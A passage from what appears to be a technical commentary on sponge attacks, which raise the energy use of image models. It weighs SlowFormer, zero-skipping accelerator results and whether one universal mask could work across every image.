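Raptis and Stratigopoulos present their mask as the first universal sponge attack on the forward pass of any kind of neural network. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as the forward pass. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe SlowFormer, a 2024 attack on image models that save computation by discarding unimportant parts of the image. A single patch, pasted into the corner of any image, makes the model process most of the parts it would otherwise discard. This adds work inside the network, but it does so by defeating an optional saving, as DeepSloth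 does.

The argument's premise doesn't hold for zero-skipping chips, because the amount of work they do depends on the input. When Krithivasan and colleagues ran 500 ordinary images through a small classifier on their simulation of the Cnvlutin accelerator, the run time varied by nearly 10 per cent. Their attack altered each image separately, and the reduction in sparsity varied by less than 5 per cent between images, so the attack doesn't depend on finding unusually vulnerable ones.

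None of this shows that one mask would work for every picture. Krithivasan and colleagues reused their altered images on other networks, but did not apply one image's alteration to other images. A flat picture activates many units in many networks, but it replaces the original picture instead of altering it. A mask would have to cancel a photograph's edges to make it flat, and those edges differ in every photograph. The attacker has an easier task with an event camera because most positions are empty, and the same added events can trigger neurons whatever is in view.

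Unlike a mask, a blurred lens smooths every picture. If flatness raises activation density in blurred photographs as it does in artificial images, an attacker could slightly increase energy use on a zero-skipping chip by smearing grease on the lens, without computing anything. The blur would also make the pictures harder to classify.
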